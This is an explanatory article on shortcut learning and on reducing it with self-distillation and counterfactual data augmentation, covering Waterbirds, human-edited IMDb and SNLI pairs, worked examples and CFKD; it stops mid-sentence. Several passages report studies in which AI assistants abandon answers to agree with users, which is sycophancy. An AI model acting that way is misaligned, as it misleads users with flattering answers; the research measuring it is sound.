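# Self-distillation and counterfactual data augmentation for reducing shortcut reliance in student models

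## Shortcuts, student models, self-distillation and counterfactual data

Researchers have tried two families of training methods, self-distillation and counterfactual data augmentation, to reduce machine-learning models' reliance on shortcuts. A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label (the answer the model should learn to give) in the training data but is not what makes the label correct. In self-distillation, a model learns from its own outputs or from those of a model no stronger than itself. In counterfactual data augmentation, a model learns from copies of training examples in which a person or a program has changed one thing and kept the rest.

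The usual example of a shortcut is the grass in photographs of cows. Most of these photographs show grass, so a network that detects grass will label most of them correctly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that do well on such pictures and fail when the cow stands on a beach. The animal is the causal feature because it determines the label and still predicts it when the scenery changes.

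A language model can use a user's opinion as a shortcut to the answer, much as an image classifier can rely on grass to recognise a cow. This behaviour is called sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants on factual questions in which the user also suggested an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by up to 27%, even when the user admitted to being unsure.

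### Why ordinary training keeps a shortcut

Standard training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to make its average error on the training data as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here x is an input, y its label, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula doesn't depend on why a prediction was right. If the presence of grass matches the label in 950 of 1,000 training photographs, a rule based only on grass is right 95% of the time, and learning that rule lowers the loss. The rule gets the other 50 photographs wrong, which raises the loss, but a large network can memorise them.

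Ease of learning matters too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that networks with several predictive features to choose from tend to settle on the simplest, such as a background texture or a watermark. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up signals unrelated to the sums.)

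Sometimes the training data contains no exceptions to a shortcut for the model to memorise. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In every training image the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the images by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. It learned position, and when the researchers moved the shapes it did no better than guessing. Nothing in the training images showed which rule was intended. A convolutional network would have avoided this shortcut by design, so the choice of model also matters. Collecting more data of the same kind is a weaker remedy, since very large datasets contain shortcuts as well.

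AI assistants are often trained on human judgements about which of two replies is better, and these judgements favour agreement with the user, though unevenly. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset of such judgements. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, although no single feature shifted the probability of preference by more than about 6%. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that preferred replies across three datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. That last finding fits the pattern of a shortcut, because training will reinforce a cue that often coincides with a good answer.

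### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

Test data drawn at random from the same source as the training data contain the same shortcuts, so a high score doesn't show whether a model recognises cows or the grass around them. Researchers therefore also test models on data in which the shortcut no longer points to the right label, and compare the scores. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) reports accuracy on familiar and shifted data, and the gap between the two. A wide gap suggests that the model relies heavily on the shortcut.

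Worst-group accuracy is a stricter version of the same idea. The researcher sorts the test examples into groups, usually one for each combination of label and shortcut, and reports accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A small calculation shows why this is needed. Take 1,000 test examples, with the shortcut agreeing with the label in 950 and pointing to the wrong label in 50. A model gets 99% of the 950 right and 20% of the 50:

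$$\frac{0.99 \times 950 + 0.20 \times 50}{1000} = \frac{940.5 + 10}{1000} = 95.05\%$$

The overall score looks excellent, but worst-group accuracy is 20%. A second model with 94% accuracy in both groups would have a lower overall score, so anyone choosing by that score would pick the first model, which fails on four out of five of the hard cases.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Waterbirds mostly appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. They compared standard training, which minimises the average loss, with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. They also varied the strength of regularisation, which discourages the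 network from fitting every training example.

| Waterbirds, test accuracy | Standard training: average | Standard training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Standard training and group DRO differ little in average accuracy but by up to 79 points in worst-group accuracy. However, group DRO has the advantage of using group labels for the training images, which standard training does not use. Delzer and Bender point out that such labels are rarely available in practice. They also found that choosing between models becomes unreliable when validation data contain very few examples from the rare groups. With 50 examples in a group, a single answer changes that group's accuracy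 by two points.

A more direct test changes only the cue and counts how often the answer changes. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven current models short moral scenarios and replayed each model's own verdict to it. They then added one line from the user before asking again. A control replay left the line out and was otherwise identical. The effect of a line is the difference between the two flip rates, averaged over N items:

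$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i^{\text{with line}} - r_i^{\text{without line}}\right)$$

The subtraction matters because models sometimes change their answers without prompting. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini flipped 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 flipped 25.5 points more often. Claude Opus 5's flip rate did not change. A mild challenge that named no alternative verdict raised GPT-5-mini's flip rate by only 4.7 points, so a low score on one phrasing of a cue does not establish that a model ignores the cue in general.

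Flip rates are also hard to interpret because they count both models that correct a mistake after a user objects and models that abandon a correct answer. Huang and Zhang's moral scenarios have no agreed right answers, so those figures measure changes in answers rather than lost accuracy. Where right answers exist, harmful flips and corrections can be counted separately. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) does this by comparing each answer given without the user's opinion to the answer given with it, separately for correct and incorrect opinions.

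### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the outputs or internal features of another, the teacher. Its original purpose was to compress a large model, or a collection of models, into a small one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, did this with soft targets, which are the teacher's probabilities for every class, rather than only with ordinary labels, which name just the correct class. For example, a teacher may give a picture of a BMW a small probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller probability of being a carrot. These relative probabilities contain information about how the teacher generalises.

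The teacher turns its raw scores z into probabilities q with the softmax function:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Raising the temperature T spreads the probability more evenly, making the small values large enough for the student to learn from. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's soft targets. In another run, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one number in the student, its bias toward answering "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

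That result shows how much a teacher can pass on about cases the student never saw in training. Soft targets can also pass on a shortcut. If the teacher relies on grass, its soft targets depend on grass too, so plain self-distillation tends to keep the shortcut.

Matching probabilities requires a measure of how far apart two sets of them are. The common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the teacher's distribution P and the student's distribution Q over the possible answers c, the forward KL is

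$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

The reverse KL swaps P and Q. Both divergences are zero when the distributions are identical, but they penalise different mistakes. Forward KL is large when the student gives very low probability to an answer that is plausible under the teacher, so minimising it pushes the student to cover all the teacher's plausible answers. Reverse KL mainly penalises giving high probability to answers that are unlikely under the teacher, so the student can concentrate on one of the teacher's high-probability answers and drop the others.

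If the teacher gives two answers 50% each and the student gives them 99% and 1%, the forward KL is about 1.61 and the reverse KL about 0.64, using natural logarithms. If the teacher instead gives 99% and 1% and the student gives 50% each, the two values swap. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that the direction of the KL matters only when student and teacher differ substantially. If the student can reproduce the teacher exactly, the best solution is the same in both directions.

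### On-policy distillation

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each choice depends on the text so far. Older methods of distillation trained the student on a fixed set of texts. In use, though, the student has to continue its own writing, including its own mistakes, and an early error can lead it into text unlike anything in its training. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, addressed this by letting the student write the training text. The teacher then scores each token of it:

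$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n} D\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

The student writes an answer y to a prompt x. At every position n, the method compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, given the same text so far. Training then reduces the average gap D. In experiments with students of 77 to 800 million parameters and a teacher of about 3 billion, Agarwal and colleagues found that this improved on the starting student 2.1 times as much as the earlier methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.

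On-policy distillation is attractive for reducing shortcut reliance because it trains the student on text the student wrote. If the student has begun to go along with a user's mistake, the training signal applies to the sentence in which it does so. This helps only if the teacher's probabilities at that point favour something better. People often pair on-policy distillation with the reverse KL, but who writes the text and which divergence to use are separate choices. Zucchet and Linderman traced the narrower range of outputs seen after on-policy distillation to the reverse KL, not to the student writing its own text.

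### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student or another of the same size. It may be an earlier copy saved during training, a deeper layer whose output serves as the target for a shallower one, or the current model given a different input. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) cites work in which students matched or outperformed teachers of the same size.

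A different input can make the teacher better informed without making it more capable. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes the procedure for mathematics. The student gets a problem, say 3 × 4, and writes an answer. A copy of the same model gets the problem, its solution, 12, and an instruction to reason the problem through for itself. This copy only supplies next-token probabilities along the student's answer, and training moves the student towards them. The solution is privileged information, which the teacher has in training and the student never sees. One danger is leakage, in which the student picks up behaviour that makes sense only for someone who already knows the answer.

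The teacher's input can also contain less than the student's. In consistency training, a model learns to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong guess, the same way it responds to that prompt without the cue.

### Two kinds of counterfactual edit

A counterfactual example is a copy of an example with only one thing changed. A label-preserving edit changes the shortcut but not the correct label, such as moving a cow from a meadow to a beach. A label-changing edit changes a causal feature and therefore the correct label, such as replacing the cow in the meadow with a sheep. For a language model given an arithmetic question that includes the user's guess, removing the guess preserves the label, while changing a number in the question and keeping the guess changes the label.

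Both kinds of counterfactual break the link between shortcut and label. In the earlier example, 950 of the 1,000 examples were agreements. If there are only two animals and two backgrounds, adding a copy of every example with the background swapped adds 950 disagreements and 50 agreements. The enlarged dataset then has 1,000 of each, so the background no longer predicts the label. Swapping the animal instead and correcting the label gives the same totals. However, a pair with the same label shows the student that the changed part is irrelevant, while a pair with different labels shows that it matters. A label-changing edit that leaves other causal features unchanged can also teach the student to ignore those features.

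The word "counterfactual" also has a related meaning that can be confused with this one. Delzer and Bender describe tools that look for the smallest change to an input that flips the model's decision. If replacing grass with sand changes the model's prediction from "cow" to "camel", the correct label is still "cow". Someone still has to judge whether an edit changed the correct label, because the model's output alone isn't enough to determine this.

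That judgement is information from outside the training data, as are the group labels in the Waterbirds experiment and the worked solution shown to a teacher. Without such information, the student is like the network trained on stars and moons, where shape and position always agreed and more training on the same images could not have separated them. The question to ask about every method is therefore what the student receives that the original training data did not contain.

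## Human-edited text pairs: why counterfactual data can help and when it fails

People can supply the missing judgement by rewriting training examples. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their labels changed. Because the workers changed only what the new label required, their edits showed which words the label depended on. An unchanged word is harder to interpret, because it may be irrelevant or the worker may just not have needed to change it. Much of the later dispute about the method comes from this ambiguity.

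### How the workers edited the text

The film reviews came from IMDb, a dataset of reviews labelled positive or negative. The researchers left out the longest fifth and drew 2,500 at random, half positive and half negative. Two workers rewrote each review to reverse its label, keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. The researchers read every rewrite and rejected about 2%. They rejected both rewrites for 60 reviews, which left 2,440 pairs, 1,707 of them for training.

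Workers swapped adjectives, inserted doubts, hinted at sarcasm and changed star ratings. One turned the "worst" scene in a sports film into the "wildest" and raised the score from 3 stars to 8. When two workers edited the same review, only about a quarter of the positions that either changed were changed by both, and the share was lower in long reviews. A review usually contains several signs of the writer's opinion, and each worker changed only some of them.

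The sentence pairs came from SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, a premise that places some students in a lecture hall entails the hypothesis that they are indoors. One worker moved the students to a soccer field, which changed the label to "contradiction". Workers rewrote the premise and the hypothesis separately, once for each of the two other labels, so every original gained four edited versions. Other workers checked the labels, and about 9% of the data failed. The final training set had 1,666 originals and 6,664 edits. The whole collection cost $10,778, at 65 cents per revision.

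### Accuracy on edited and unfamiliar text

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on the reviews. The table shows results for a linear classifier that uses word frequencies, a recurrent network without pretraining, and BERT, a pretrained language model. Each cell gives accuracy on original test reviews, then on edited ones.

| Training reviews | Linear classifier | Recurrent network | BERT |
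|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% / 51.0% | 79.3% / 55.7% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,700 edits | 58.3% / 91.2% | 62.5% / 89.1% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their edits | 83.7% / 87.3% | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% / 60.9% | 86.3% / 68.0% | 93.2% / 88.3% |

After training on originals alone, the linear classifier did no better than guessing on edited reviews because it had given weight to words that only describe a genre. "Horror" was among the words that counted most strongly towards a negative review, and "romantic" was among those that counted most strongly towards a positive one. A worker who turned a negative review of a horror film into a positive one left "horror" in place, so the word appears with both labels in the combined data and no longer predicts either. Collecting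 more originals was a poor substitute for editing, since the linear classifier still reached only 60.9% on edited reviews after training on 19,000 originals.

The scores on edited reviews may overstate the method's benefit, because the same pool of workers wrote the edits for training and testing. A model could gain by learning the workers' habits, and BERT could tell originals from edits 77.3% of the time. Text from other sources is a fairer test. Training on the edited pairs instead of the same number of originals raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of classifier and these three sources, the edited pairs gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons.

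In the inference data, the wording of the hypothesis was a shortcut. A network that saw no premises could label 69% of the original test pairs correctly after training on the full SNLI dataset. It reached 60.2% with 8,300 original examples and 44.0% with 8,300 examples that included the edits. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%. Much of the drop from 60.2% to 44.0% comes from the edited premises, which pair the same hypothesis with different premises and labels.

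For BERT, which received both sentences as input, including the edits in the training set raised accuracy on edited premises but lowered it on ordinary SNLI pairs. Compared with a training set of the same size containing only originals, accuracy rose from 44.6% to 64.6% on edited premises and fell from 77.8% to 73.5% on ordinary pairs. Training on 500,000 originals gave 90.4% on ordinary pairs but only 54.3% on edited premises.

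### Why a model uses a shortcut when better evidence is present

Words such as "excellent" and "awful" were in the original reviews too, so a model could have ignored genre from the start. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, suggest that it doesn't because it perceives the causal feature imperfectly. In their toy model a hidden common cause z affects both a causal feature x₁ and a shortcut x₂, but only x₁ affects the label y. With every coefficient set to 1,

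$$x_1 = z + u_1,\qquad x_2 = z + u_2,\qquad y = x_1 + u_y$$

where the u terms are independent noise. Linear regression gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. Now suppose the model sees only a blurred version of x₁, with extra noise of variance v. If z, u₁ and u₂ each have variance 1, the weights become

$$\beta_1 = \frac{3}{3+2v},\qquad \beta_2 = \frac{v}{3+2v}$$

At v = 1, the causal feature has a weight of 0.6 and the shortcut 0.2. As the noise grows, the causal weight approaches 0 and the shortcut weight approaches 0.5. The shortcut is useful because it carries information about z, and therefore about the part of x₁ that the noise hides. Text has no literal measurement noise, but a network trained on a limited number of reviews forms only a rough representation of sentiment, and the researchers argue that the effect is similar. Editing the causal feature sets x₁ independently of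 z, so x₂ no longer carries information about the label, and its weight is zero even when x₁ is noisy.

The researchers tested this account by replacing words with random ones. If workers edited the causal words, randomising those words should make a model rely more on shortcuts and do worse on unfamiliar text. Randomising the other words should do less harm there, or even help. The researchers trained a linear classifier on 1,700 original reviews. Randomising all the edited words cut its accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 points on Yelp. Randomising the remaining words instead cut IMDb accuracy by about 10 points and raised Yelp accuracy by 1.5 points.

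BERT's results fit the prediction less well. Its Yelp accuracy fell by 31.4 points when noise replaced the edited words and by 13.6 points when noise replaced the other words, where the prediction called for a gain. When the researchers instead selected words using automatic measures of influence on the classifier, the results did not follow the predicted pattern. This supports the view that the workers added information that could not be obtained from the model.

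The researchers also tested whether programs could replace the workers. They used four style-transfer systems, which rewrite text to change its tone, to turn positive reviews negative and negative ones positive. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored between 61.8% and 78.4% with these rewrites, 80.0% with the same number of original reviews and 83.3% with human edits. Those systems date from 2020 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about edits by current language models.

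### A worked example with four features

The ambiguity of unchanged words is easiest to see with yes-or-no features. Suppose both labels are equally common, and three causal features each match the label 90% of the time, with independent errors. A shortcut matches the label 95% of the time in training but only 50% at test, which is no better than chance.

The best classifier on the training data adds up votes, giving each feature a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right:

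$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.20 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94$$

If the causal features split two to one, their net vote is 2.20 and the shortcut overrules them. If all three agree, their vote is 6.59 and they overrule the shortcut. The classifier therefore follows the shortcut unless all three causal features oppose it. When the shortcut is right, the classifier fails only if all three causal features are wrong, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. When the shortcut is wrong, it succeeds only if all three are right, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Its accuracy is

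$$\text{training: } 0.95\times0.999 + 0.05\times0.729 = 0.9855$$

$$\text{test: } 0.50\times0.999 + 0.50\times0.729 = 0.864$$

Now add a copy of every example with only the shortcut flipped and the label kept. The shortcut matches the label in 95% of the originals and 5% of the copies, or 50% overall, so its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The causal features still match 90% of the time in both halves. The best classifier takes their majority vote, which is right when at least two of the three are right:

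$$0.9^3 + 3\times0.9^2\times0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972$$

Suppose instead that each copy flips the first causal feature and the label, and leaves everything else alone. The first feature still matches the label 90% of the time, since both changed together. The shortcut again matches in 95% of originals and 5% of copies. But the second and third causal features now match in 90% of originals and 10% of copies:

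$$\frac{0.90 + 0.10}{2} = 0.50$$

In this dataset, they look exactly as uninformative as the shortcut. Combining them doesn't help either, because once the first feature is known, no combination of the other three changes the odds of the label. The best classifier uses the first feature alone and is right 90.0% of the time.

| Copies added to the training data | Test accuracy, shortcut right | Test accuracy, shortcut wrong | Test accuracy overall |
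|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| Shortcut flipped, label kept | 97.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| First causal feature and label flipped | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| All three causal features and label flipped | 97.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

The last row shows that label-changing edits can do as well as label-preserving ones if they cover every causal feature. Partial edits still beat no edits here, but that depends on how badly the shortcut fails at test. If the shortcut matches the label with probability q, the classifier trained without copies scores 0.729 + 0.27q, which exceeds 90% once q passes about 0.633. A model trained on partial edits can therefore do worse than one trained on the original data when the shortcut still works fairly well in a new setting.

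### The same argument in a linear model

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, work through this problem with continuous features. In their model the label comes first and produces the features, as a reviewer's opinion produces the words of a review. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The causal features x_r and the shortcut features x_s vary around averages that depend on it:

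$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, I),\qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, I)$$

Here μ_r and μ_s are vectors, and their lengths measure how strongly each group of features indicates the label. A linear model trained with squared error on unlimited data has weights

$$\hat{w} = \mathrm{Cov}(x,x)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$$

so a feature's weight depends on how it varies with the label and with the other features. If both vectors have length 1, the solution is μ_r/3 for the causal features and μ_s/3 for the shortcut. The training data give the model no reason to treat the two groups differently.

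A complete edit moves the causal features to the average of the opposite class, a shift of −2yμ_r, and reverses the label. The shortcut stays where it was. Among the originals, the covariance of the shortcut with the label is μ_s. Among the copies it is −μ_s, because the shortcut has kept its old value while the label has changed sign. Over the whole dataset,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_s, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_s + \tfrac{1}{2}(-\mu_s) = 0$$

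The covariance between the shortcut and the causal features cancels in the same way, so the shortcut does not help prediction indirectly either. The causal features changed together with the label, so they keep their covariance with it, μ_r. The new weights are μ_r/2 on the causal features and 0 on the shortcut, the same as in a model that ignores the shortcut.

The causal features can be divided into x_r1, which the editors change, and x_r2, which they leave alone. The analysis of the shortcut also applies to x_r2. Its covariance with the label is μ_r2 among the originals and −μ_r2 among the copies, so its weight falls to zero. The training procedure cannot distinguish unchanged causal features from unchanged non-causal ones.

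Joshi and He also calculate when partial edits are worse than none. They measure error as the average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's, on test data where the shortcut is random noise. Without edits, the error is 1/6. Let m be the share of the causal signal in the edited features, given by the squared length of μ_r1. They state that partial edits give a larger error whenever m is below about 0.767.

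That threshold appears to be too high. One term of the published proof omits the correlation between the edited and unedited causal features, which exists because both follow the label. With it restored, the error after partial edits is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{m}{1+m}$$

which exceeds 1/6 when m is below 1/2. Test accuracy gives the same threshold. Without edits the model is right 76.0% of the time, and with partial edits it is right with probability Φ(√m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That equals 76.0% at m = 1/2, 71.8% at m = 1/3 and 84.1% when the edits cover everything. The qualitative conclusion survives the correction: editing a small part of the causal signal can leave a model worse off than not editing at all.

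### Partial edits in real data

To see whether this happens with human edits, Joshi and He sorted the inference edits of Kaushik and colleagues by type. Workers had replaced single words, inserted words, added or removed a negation, or rewritten a phrase. Joshi and He then trained RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and tested it on each type separately. They trained the baseline on 1,400 unedited examples.

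| Training data | Test: single-word changes | Test: insertions | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Single-word changes | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase changes | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Models did well on the type of edit they were trained on but often fell below the baseline on the others. A model trained on insertions scored 14 points lower on negation edits than one trained without edits. The negation test set has only 80 examples, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the same model also lost 7 points on single-word changes, which have 406 test examples. Training on phrase changes transferred better, probably because they are a broad category that includes many single-word changes.

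The effect was weaker when edits made up a small part of the data. In an experiment with 7,000 examples, 10% of them edits, models trained on one type of edit mostly stayed close to the baseline on the others. The original examples evidently kept the remaining causal features informative. Results also differed by task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, training on single-word edits improved accuracy on every type of edit tested, including a rise from 61.0% to 70.8% on changes to number words. Training on negation edits helped less and slightly lowered accuracy on two types.

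### The negative result on inference data

The money spent on human edits could instead pay for new examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared these options in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa separately on three datasets: the 8,300 inference examples that include the human edits, 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and the 1,700 originals on which the edits were based. They tested the models on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with premises from ten sources of text.

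Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy on MNLI, but the edited set did no better than an equal number of ordinary examples. Huang and colleagues cite Khashabi and colleagues, who similarly found that edited question-answering data were worth collecting only if an edit cost less than a new example. If the two cost about the same, as Huang and colleagues assume, minimal edits have no obvious advantage.

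One likely reason is lack of variety, because an edited sentence repeats most of the words of its original. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size and 21,500 in the originals alone.

The choice of test also matters. The edits raised BERT's accuracy on edited premises by 20 points, so they did weaken the shortcut in the hypothesis. But MNLI was collected in much the same way as SNLI, and the same shortcut may still work there. In that case, a model that ignores it gains little, as in the worked example when q is high. Kaushik and colleagues similarly note in their follow-up that associations between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews may fail for kitchen appliances but hold for audiobooks.

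That explanation cannot account for the results on negation. Huang and colleagues also tested the models with "and false is not true" added to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation word without changing the right answer. In SNLI, models can use such words as a shortcut for predicting "contradiction". The model trained with edits did worse on this test than either the model trained with ordinary examples or the one trained on the 1,700 originals. Huang and colleagues suspected that the workers' edits had strengthened the shortcut.

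Joshi and He found that, among examples with a negation word in the hypothesis, a larger share were labelled "contradiction" in the edited data than in the originals. When workers had to turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradictory one, "no" was among the words they inserted most often. Models trained on unedited examples scored 57.5% on the added-phrase test, compared with 49.6% for those trained on edited examples. On natural MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not labelled "contradiction", accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. The edits also strengthened the association between heavy word overlap and "entailment". Human edits can therefore remove one shortcut and strengthen another, because people told to change as little as possible settle on a few easy changes.

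### Responses to the negative result

The amount of data explains part of the disagreement. Joshi and He found that inference edits improved accuracy on MNLI when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, unedited examples caught up and then did better, since each new one can introduce a causal feature that the edits never change. Pretraining has a similar effect. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edits and 59.7% without, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. This may also help explain why the film-review experiments looked so favourable, since the largest gains came in models with little or no pretraining.

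If narrow edits are the problem, more varied ones should help. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, and accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) dropped the requirement of minimal change and generated rewrites of film reviews that reversed the sentiment with larger changes in wording. Training on these rewrites improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar text, in some settings by more than human edits did. Looser edits are less likely to leave some causal features still matching the original label, but they also make it less clear which words mattered.

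More edits are not always better, even when a program can easily generate them. *CREST* (2023) reports that human edits improved its classifier on every unfamiliar dataset it used. Generated edits equal in number to 4% of the full IMDb training set helped more than the human edits. With edits for 85% of the set, accuracy on unfamiliar data began to fall, but it rose again with edits for the entire set. The paper attributes this recovery to tuning how much the edits counted in training.

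*PairCFR* (2024) keeps the human-edited pairs but changes the training. It uses contrastive learning, which makes a model's internal representations of examples more alike when their labels match and less alike when they differ. Ordinary training makes no direct use of the pairing between an original and its edit. *Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning* (Zhou, Wu and Ng, 2023) shifts the network's internal features instead of using written edits. In the basic version of this method, the network's own features and weights determine the shifts, so it receives no outside judgement like that of the crowd workers.

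### Fallacy detection in 2026

Recent work on fallacy detection uses specially written examples to look for a shortcut rather than to remove one. A fallacy detector reads an argument and decides whether its reasoning is faulty. Detectors can score well on this task: BERT reached an F1 score of 0.86, out of a possible 1, on the test set of *CoCoLoFa* (2024), a collection of news comments. (F1 combines the share of fallacies a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

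Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) argue in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* that scores on fallacy benchmarks largely reflect a shortcut. An argument about the climate that cites a talk-show host commits the fallacy of appeal to authority, while one that cites a climatologist may be sound. Both use the same pattern of reasoning, and the causal feature is whether the person cited is a real expert. But valid arguments that share a pattern with a fallacy are rare in the standard datasets. Two annotators found only 3 among 183 examples labelled as free of fallacies. A detector can therefore score well by recognising an appeal to authority without judging whether the person cited is an expert.

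To separate the two features, Singh and colleagues had a language model write new valid arguments that use the same pattern as a fallacy. A detector trained on *CoCoLoFa* wrongly flagged 16.6% of the dataset's own valid comments and 58.9% of the new arguments. As a control, they generated arguments on the same topics with a different pattern of reasoning. The detector labeled only 0.4% of these as the original fallacy and 85.9% as the fallacy that matched their new pattern. This comparison is more informative than the raw false-alarm rates, because the detector also flagged 93.5% of the control arguments, and only 77.5% of those passed validity checks.

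An earlier 2026 study by Singh also built counterfactual valid arguments, in that case by minimal editing. Singh and colleagues report that the study found a real and persistent bias in fallacy detection but did not explain why the bias does not show up in the standard datasets.

A fallacy detector's false-positive rate can depend heavily on the test items. When Singh and colleagues trained a detector on Reddit comments, it flagged 5.7% of the valid comments in that dataset but 62.0% of valid arguments built on a fallacy's pattern. A low false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many test items were valid arguments that resemble fallacies.

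They rejected minimal edits for their own test because an edited argument keeps most of the words of the original fallacy, so a detector could flag it because of either its pattern of reasoning or the leftover wording. They trained their detectors on the standard datasets, not on counterfactual pairs, so their results don't show whether training on such pairs would reduce the 58.9% false alarm rate.

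## Counterfactual images checked by a teacher

The crowd workers who edited film reviews had to write each edit and make sure it fitted its new label. With images, a program can make the edits, so people only have to judge them. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). A generator alters an image until a trained student changes its answer. A teacher, who can be a person, then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the student was relying on a shortcut, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

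The method grew out of a toxicology task, counting follicles in microscope images of rat ovaries. A "primordial" follicle has a single ring of granulosa cells around the egg cell, and a "growing" one has more. Growing follicles are usually larger, so size is a shortcut. The researchers first tried heat maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a decision, but these did not reveal what the model was using. Counterfactual images showed that it was using size, because the generator changed a follicle's size to turn one type into the other.

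### One image through the loop

In another experiment, Bender and colleagues trained a student to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They added a copyright tag to the corner of each picture and tied its opacity to hair colour. In the extreme version, the tag's opacity was enough to classify every training image correctly. Students trained on such data scored as low as 50%, no better than guessing, on test images where the tag was unrelated to hair colour.

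Take one training photograph x of a blond person. The generator looks for a small change δ after which the student f gives the target answer, "not blond":

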